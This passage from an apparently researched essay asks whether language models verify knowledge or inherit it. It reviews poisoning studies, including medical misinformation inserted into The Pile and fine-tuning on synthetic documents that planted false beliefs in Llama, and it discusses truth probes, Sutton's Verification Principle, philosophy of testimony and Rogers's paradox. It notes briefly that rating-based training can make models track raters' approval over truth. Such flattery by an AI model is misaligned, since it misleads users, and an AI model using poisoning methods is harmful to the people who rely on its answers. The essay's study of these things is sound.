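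Li and colleagues think models learn to give formal texts more weight because those texts tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they made up two groups of newspapers and attributed conflicting details about the same people to them. For some people, neutral texts also backed the groups' details. For the rest, each group's version appeared once, without support. When the neutral texts backed one group nine to one, the model came to prefer that group's version even for people whose details had no support. When they backed both groups equally, it had no preference.

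The same method worked on style. Equal support for newspapers and novels removed the preference for newspapers, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it. A learned preference for good sources can therefore shift to whichever sources most texts agree with, even when those texts are wrong. These experiments used fine-tuning on invented data, and Li and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to real data sets.

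### Planted falsehoods

A model may learn bad information even when reliable sources on a subject far outnumber unreliable ones. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack by putting medical misinformation into The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to a summary by NYU Langone, the New York medical centre.

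Planted false text that makes up only 0.001 percent of a training collection, or one token in every 100,000, can still be a large share of what a model reads about a particular drug. This is because most of the collection has nothing to do with medicine. If genuine text about the drug makes up 0.002 percent of the collection, a third of what the model reads about it is false.

According to the paper's supplement, most of the medical terms in The Pile came from two collections of biomedical papers and abstracts. The model had plenty of text from careful sources, but any extra weight it had learned to give them didn't fully protect it.

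The researchers' remedy is to compare the model's answers with a *knowledge graph*, a database of established medical relationships, rather than rely on the model's judgement. This could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the technology site Hackster. How well it works depends on how well people keep the database correct.

Many false documents that are consistent with each other can have a larger effect on a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write articles, textbook passages and papers describing a world in which a false claim was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained chat model, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

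One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F, when the normal temperature is 350 °F. The model used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. For most kinds of claim, models stuck to the falsehood even after the researchers told them they had been trained on something false and asked them to reason from first principles. The researchers found that training on varied documents, rather than rewordings of the same passage, was important for making the falsehood affect other answers.

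The model's earlier knowledge offered some protection, and claims that contradicted basic science were much less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Much more of what a model has read conflicts with a false law of gravity than with a false oven temperature.

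### Truth or agreement

Slocum and colleagues also found that when a planted claim was plausible, the models' activations for it often resembled those for things the models had learned in pretraining. Enough consistent text supporting a falsehood can therefore shift an internal signal that separates true from false statements.

Several teams have found that a single linear probe can separate true statements from false ones on many subjects, from arithmetic to capital cities. But researchers usually train probes on statements whose truth is well known, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Because these statements are both true and widely accepted, the probes' success doesn't show that the model has worked out which claims are true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts about the physical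 world.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers a partial test, using claims that people in some past era believed but that we now know are false. The researchers trained one probe on ordinary true and false statements, and another to separate what the era believed from what it too considered false. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations, so the truth probe is tracking something other than whether somebody once believed a claim. It could still be tracking what present-day texts agree on, since they agree that the old beliefs were wrong. The researchers also warn that the truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

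A sharper test needs claims that nearly all of a model's training text gets wrong. Nobody can list such claims for a current model, because people would have to discover the errors first. For a model trained only on old text, some of these errors are now known. If the signal follows agreement, a probe on a model trained only on text up to 1930 should place "human cells have 48 chromosomes" on the true side.

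*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with only two outcomes has to label every statement true or false, even one that isn't settled either way, such as a contested claim or a claim about something absent from the training text. It sometimes does so with high confidence. Even a probe that separated true from false perfectly would not show which claims anyone had checked, because an unchecked claim may be true.

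## Whether relying on other people's checks amounts to verifying

If all four premises hold, a language model asked for lead's melting point gives the right answer because chemists measured it. But the model has never melted any lead, and if the chemists had all made the same mistake, it would give the wrong figure just as readily. On a strict view, a system in that position has verified nothing, though hardly anyone who knows lead's melting point has melted lead either.

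### The Verification Principle

Sutton took the strict view in three short notes in November 2001. In the first, Sutton (2001) asked whether people or the machine should be responsible for keeping an AI system's knowledge correct. He answered in the last, *Verification, The Key to AI*, with what he called the Verification Principle, under which the knowledge that an AI system can "create and maintain" is limited to what the system is able to verify without people's help.

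Sutton was criticising databases such as Cyc, into which people type facts by hand. Such a database may contain the sentence "Birds have wings", but it can't look at a bird, so somebody has to find and fix its errors. He thought chess programs did better. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, searched through the positions that could follow each move, and Sutton counted this search as verifying the move. But Deep Blue could not assess its scoring formula, which people had tuned.

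In the second note, Sutton explained why sensors alone are not enough. Suppose a robot's software labels something a doorway and the robot then can't get through it. Unless the robot can detect the failure and use it to correct later labels, people have to correct them. A program that recognises chairs in pictures has the same problem. A robot that tries to sit down and measures whether it succeeded can improve its own judgment of what it can sit on. By this standard, connecting a camera to a language model would not make the model a verifier.

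Maintaining knowledge means keeping it correct as errors come to light and the world changes, and a text learner with fixed weights can't do this. A model whose training text ended in 2022 would give 83 as the number of Saturn's known moons. Astronomers have since confirmed many more, but the model will keep giving that number until its developers retrain it or give it access to current sources. The astronomers, writers and developers maintain the knowledge in this case.

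It is less clear what Sutton meant by creating knowledge, but he probably didn't mean every way of acquiring it. That would make the principle too strict, because a pupil who read lead's melting point in a textbook wouldn't know it until she had melted some. His second note concerns knowledge that a system "has gained or been given", so a system can evidently receive knowledge first and verify it later. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the podcast he recorded with his former student Khurram Javed, he also called learning from others extremely important.

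The principle is much more plausible if creating knowledge means discovering something new, and a talk by Sutton supports this reading. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as generating options, testing them and keeping the ones that work, much as Campbell had described the growth of knowledge. A model that skips the test may produce a good new idea, but it can't tell that it is good. Sutton exempted systems that have some way to evaluate their output, including AlphaProof, whose mathematical proofs a computer can check, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can run the code it writes.

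The word vectors that picked out thermoelectric materials fit this account, since somebody still had to make and measure the compounds. Deduction is an easier case, because a learner that has read the distances between three towns can work out how far each is from the well without going there. Sutton would probably accept this as verification, since he accepted Deep Blue's search, but the answer is only as accurate as the distances, which other people measured.

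The notes were less successful as a forecast. Sutton expected that systems whose errors people had to correct would stay brittle, and no larger than people could monitor and understand. Language models are still unreliable in some ways, as their handling of retracted papers shows, but they cover far more subjects than any team of programmers could have covered by entering knowledge by hand. The argument from inherited checks offers an explanation, which is that the checking was spread over everyone who measured something and wrote down the result, and developers only had to collect the writing.

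Sutton's statements in 2026 are mostly about what happens after training. In his MIT lecture, The Tech reported, he said that an intelligent agent has to be able to tell for itself that it is doing well. In the podcast, he argued that the world is far more complicated than any mind, so every mind works with rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. An interviewer objected that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, does update its code-completion model as people use it. Javed accepted this as continual learning but called it inefficient because it pools data from many users. Updating a network on one example at a time damages what it has already learned. Sutton thinks this problem can be solved, though he said at MIT that the lack of reliable continual learning is the main reason he can't yet show large examples of his own design.

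An agent that passed Sutton's test might still lack knowledge. Researchers in his tradition express what an agent knows as predictions about its own sensations and behaviour, and the agent can compare these predictions with what happens next. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) concedes that it is unclear how far such predictions count as knowledge.

### Learning from what other people say

People also rely on checks they didn't make, and philosophers have long asked what entitles them to do so. Philosophers use the word *testimony* for what people are told, in speech or writing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, one of the main disputes is whether testimony can justify a belief on its own or only with support from perception, memory and inference.

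Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from other people's reports. But Hume held that we may rely on reports only because we have found by experience that they usually match the facts. A woman who has caught her bus at the printed time on 200 mornings has good reason to trust the timetable on the next one.

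The philosopher C. A. J. Coady replied in 1992 that nobody could gather enough of this experience alone. The same woman is sure that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, that blood circulates, and that she was born on the date in her passport, but she has never compared any of these reports with the facts. If she counts other people's comparisons, she is relying on testimony to show that testimony is reliable. Small children are a further problem for Hume, since they learn a great deal from their parents before they can assess anyone's record. Coady concluded that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects on a par with perception, memory and deduction, according to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*.

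A text learner is in a worse position than the woman at the bus stop, because it has never compared a report with the thing reported. It can learn that the Courier usually agrees with other texts, but those texts are testimony too, so it can't escape the circle that Coady found in Hume's account. The main exceptions are claims it can test by reasoning. If a page gives 17 × 23 as 395, a learner that can multiply can reject the claim without relying on a witness.

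Coady's own view is more favorable to the text learner, since it doesn't require a stock of first-hand comparisons. But he argued that people, who can also see and remember, may trust testimony without first proving it reliable. That doesn't settle whether a learner with only testimony may do the same. Trust also has to give way when there is reason for doubt, and a learner that trusted every medical paper until another text contradicted it would have accepted bixonimania as real. Coady's account therefore doesn't remove the need for premise 4.

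John Hardwig wrote about a more specific kind of trust, that of non-experts in experts. He opened *Epistemic dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He thought it would be a mistake to check them all himself, because he would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs" (quoted in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to him). Scientists depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at particular numbers in it.

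If each of the 99 physicists knew only what he or she had personally verified, none of them would know the paper's result. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who applies the Verification Principle to the mere possession of knowledge. Hardwig thought that depending on experts has a drawback, since a non-expert's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. The reply argues instead that a good reason to think the expert has good reasons is itself evidence.

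Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, notes that Hardwig wavered over how blind this trust is, calling it "at least partially blind" in one passage of a later paper and simply blind in others. Goldman also discusses a distinction between *fundamental* authority, which a speaker has even if the hearer knows nothing about him, and *derivative* authority, which rests on the hearer's reasons for thinking the speaker is well placed to know. Definitions with a reliable tag had something like derivative authority for the model that learned to rely on them, because the model used the tag's earlier record.

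Hardwig's non-expert resembles a text learner in most respects. But he could have a mechanic rebuild his carburettor and see whether the car still stalled, though he could not run a comparable check on whether smoking causes lung cancer. People who depend on experts therefore sometimes find out that an expert was wrong, while a text learner finds out only if somebody writes about the mistake before training ends.

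### The teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

So far the text learner has been the listener. When it answers a question, it becomes the speaker, and its users depend on its testimony. It isn't obvious that a model believes anything, so can users learn from what it tells them?

Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, describe the natural view that we learn from speakers because they pass on knowledge they already have. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejected this view with an imagined case, retold in *Learning from Words*, Philosophy Now's review of her book. Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, admits that the evidence is overwhelmingly against her belief and that she holds it on faith. But she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so after some research she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.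 The pupils believe her. Lackey concludes that they know it, though Stella doesn't, because what matters is whether a speaker's statements are reliable, not whether she believes them.

Stella is the closest match to a language model in this literature. If Lackey is right, someone can learn lead's melting point from a chatbot without first settling whether the chatbot knows it. But Stella's statements are reliable because she felt a duty to look up the evidence and set her own opinion aside. A model has no sense of duty, so its reliability has to come from training that favours checked claims. Stella's reliability also depends on her sources. If she had used biology textbooks from 1930, she would have taught her pupils that human cells have 48 chromosomes.

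Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* reports an objection to the example. The person from whom Stella got the claim that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* does know it, so the knowledge may have passed through her to the pupils without her having it. The objection fits the argument from inherited checks, which also traces a model's answer back to someone who made the check. It is harder to apply to the model that named City 50337, since none of its training examples named the city. However, some philosophers argue that a hearer who weighs uncertain reports correctly can come to know something that nobody in the chain knew.

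### Inherited constraint and live correction

Reynolds asks which errors a system can still catch, while philosophers of testimony ask whether a belief is knowledge. He assesses an *arrangement*, his term for a language model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors and reviewers active for a particular task. A library that the system can't consult during the task is not part of the arrangement.

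He distinguishes two ways the world can affect what an arrangement produces. In the first, which he calls derivative answerability, corrections that people made before training shape the output through the weights, and later changes in the facts cannot affect it. In the second, the arrangement receives fresh evidence while it works, such as a new record, a sensor reading or a test result. It compares this evidence with what it was about to produce and revises the output if the two differ.

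Reynolds gives five conditions for fresh evidence to lead to a correction. Suppose a hardware shop has a chatbot that tells customers whether a part is in stock.

| Condition | What it requires | How the shop's chatbot could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Changes in the facts reach the arrangement | It reads a stock list from last month |
| Detectability | The arrangement can register a mismatch | It has today's list but never compares its answers with it |
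| Independence | The check doesn't repeat the error it should catch | The list is compiled from the chatbot's own earlier answers |
| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to act on | An alarm shows that one of today's answers was wrong, but not which |
| Effective uptake | The mismatch can lead to an improvement in time | The correction arrives after the customer has driven to the shop |

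Each condition must hold at least to a small degree, and all of them must hold along one connected path. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate, well-calibrated monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer drifts, but everyone ignores the warnings. The thermometer stays wrong even though the first four conditions hold.

If a user points out an error and the chatbot revises its answer, the correction may last only for that conversation. The weights haven't changed, so unless the system stores the correction somewhere, the chatbot will be just as likely to make the same error with the next user.

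The five conditions don't require the target to be the truth, so they can hold even for propaganda. An editor at a party newspaper knows the current party line, spots a departure from it, can tell which sentence is at fault, and fixes it before printing. She may satisfy all five conditions with the party line as the target. Reynolds sees a similar danger in post-training on human ratings, which can teach a model to track what raters like, including agreement and a confident manner.

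Training against a *verifier*, a program that marks answers right or wrong, is different because the model's mistakes, such as writing a program that fails a test, change its weights. Reynolds accepts that all five conditions can hold while the verifier runs, provided that its tests are good enough and don't share the model's mistakes. This correction ends when training does. The model keeps better habits, and its output reflects checks against a real standard, but those checks are also in the past. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker still can't tell anyone whether today's sales figure is right. This applies to the mathematics and programming successes behind Patel's argument that text gives a useful starting point, because the training that followed added the results of the verifier's past checks to what the model had already learned from human text.

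Both accounts cover Claude Code, one of Sutton's exceptions, because it makes a live check when it runs a program and reads the error message. The underlying model makes no such check when it writes the same program in a chat window without tools, however many tests it passed in training.

Reynolds doesn't yet have evidence that his classification predicts how systems behave. He proposes experiments, including one with two kinds of medical question. He expects access to records to help with questions that a published guideline answers, and a measuring instrument to help with questions about a particular patient's state. If access to records helped equally with both, that would count against his classification. So far he has analysed only simulated data, which he says can't establish the claim. He also expects training on text to preserve general patterns better than exact quotations, identifiers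 and lists of authors. This fits earlier findings that chatbots have invented references and the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

### Passing on knowledge and finding it

In 2023, the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik made a similar distinction between transmission and truth-seeking. They regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print and libraries, which lets people use what others have learned. Truth-seeking means finding out what the world is like by perceiving it, acting on it and revising your ideas when the results are unexpected. A small child does both when she learns the word "magnet" from her father and then goes round the kitchen to see what it sticks to.

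To test the difference, researchers asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object people most often mention together with a compass, but tracing a round-bottomed teapot works. Children were good at choosing such objects, while the models of the time were generally worse at it. The result is weak evidence about current models. The test also measured the ability to use familiar objects in new ways, which a model could improve without any new contact with the world.

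The distinction doesn't depend on that experiment. A library can transmit many truths, as Popper's survivors found, so the distinction is not between truth and falsehood. But a library has no way of detecting that one of its books has gone out of date. How much this matters depends on how many people are still finding things out.

### When few people still check

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model of a population in which some people learn for themselves and others copy. In a version with invented numbers, everyone chooses a valley to hunt in each season, and only one valley has game. Hunting in the right valley scores 1 and hunting in a wrong one scores 0. Some people check where the game is, which always gives the right answer but takes 0.2 off their score, leaving them with 0.8. Others copy by going where a randomly chosen person went last season, which takes nothing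 off their score. Between seasons, the game moves to a new valley with probability 0.1, and last season's answers are then all wrong.

Let $p$ be the share of people who copy, and $q$ the chance that a copier is right once things have settled down. A copier is right if the game hasn't moved and the person she copied was right. That person was a checker with probability $1-p$, and otherwise a copier who was right with probability $q$. So

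$$q = 0.9\,\big[(1-p) + pq\big], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{0.9\,(1-p)}{1-0.9p}$$

Because copying is free, $q$ is also its average payoff.

| Share who copy | Payoff from copying | Payoff from checking | Share of all answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.90 | 0.80 | almost 100% |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 97% |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 53% |
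| 99% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 9% |

The first copiers do better than the checkers because nearly everyone they could copy has checked. As more people copy, they increasingly copy each other, and their answers may be many seasons old. When 56 percent of people copy, both strategies have an average payoff of 0.8 and nobody gains by switching. That is the same payoff everyone would have received if copying had never been possible. Anthropologists call this Rogers's paradox because people usually assume that learning from others made our species better off.

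The balance at 56 percent holds only if copiers notice when copying serves them badly. A hunter in an empty valley notices at once, but someone who asks a chatbot when a footbridge opened and gets the wrong year may never find out. She then has no reason to go back to checking, and the share of people who copy can rise well past the point where copying is worthwhile. Machine-written text also adds copies without adding anyone who checks.

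Checking may also become less rewarding. A newspaper can afford fewer reporters if it loses readers to chatbots that summarise its reports. If the reward for checking fell from 0.8 to 0.5, checking and copying would be equally rewarding when 89 percent of people copied, and only 56 percent of all answers would be right.

How much this matters depends on how often the fact changes. If the game moved with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, 90 percent of people could copy and the copiers would still be right 91 percent of the time. If it never moved and people copied without error, a few checkers would eventually be enough for everybody. Lead's melting point is close to this case, as long as nobody miscopies it. A copying error has the same effect in the model as a move, so a fixed fact that writers miscopy one time in ten would need as much rechecking as the hunting grounds do.

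Rogers's copiers each copy one person, while a language model learns from many texts at once. The most common answer in those texts is often right when individual answers aren't, but answers that have gone out of date are coherent errors, because they all agree with each other. Suppose that 60 percent of people copy and 40 percent check, everyone is right, and then the game moves once to a new valley. The next season only the 40 percent who check are right. If each copier follows a random person, which resembles frequency matching, the share who are right grows to 64 percent, then 78, then 87. If the copiers all follow the most common answer instead, as a model does at a temperature near zero, they choose the old valley every season, because 60 percent of people were there the season before. Lowering the temperature helped the chess models by removing scattered blunders, but here it would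 keep the copiers in the wrong valley for good.

Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed a way out of the paradox in 2007. Their *critical* learners copy first and check for themselves only if the copied answer turns out badly. In the hunting example, a critical learner would try last season's valley and search for another only if it was empty. If everyone did this, everyone would end each season with the right answer. Copying would work nine times in ten, for a payoff of 1, and the tenth time the learner would have to search, for a payoff of 0.8. The average would be 0.98, assuming that trying an empty valley didn't reduce the payoff. Even if testing the copied answer reduced the payoff by 0.1 each time, the average would be 0.88, compared with 0.8 for checking from scratch.

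A programming tool that writes code in the usual way, runs it, and investigates only when a test fails is a critical learner in this sense. It gets most of the benefit of what others have learned and needs few checks of its own. The method depends on having an easy test that exposes a bad answer, as there is in coding and hunting. Checking the year a footbridge opened may take a trip to the council archive, which few of the people who ask will make.
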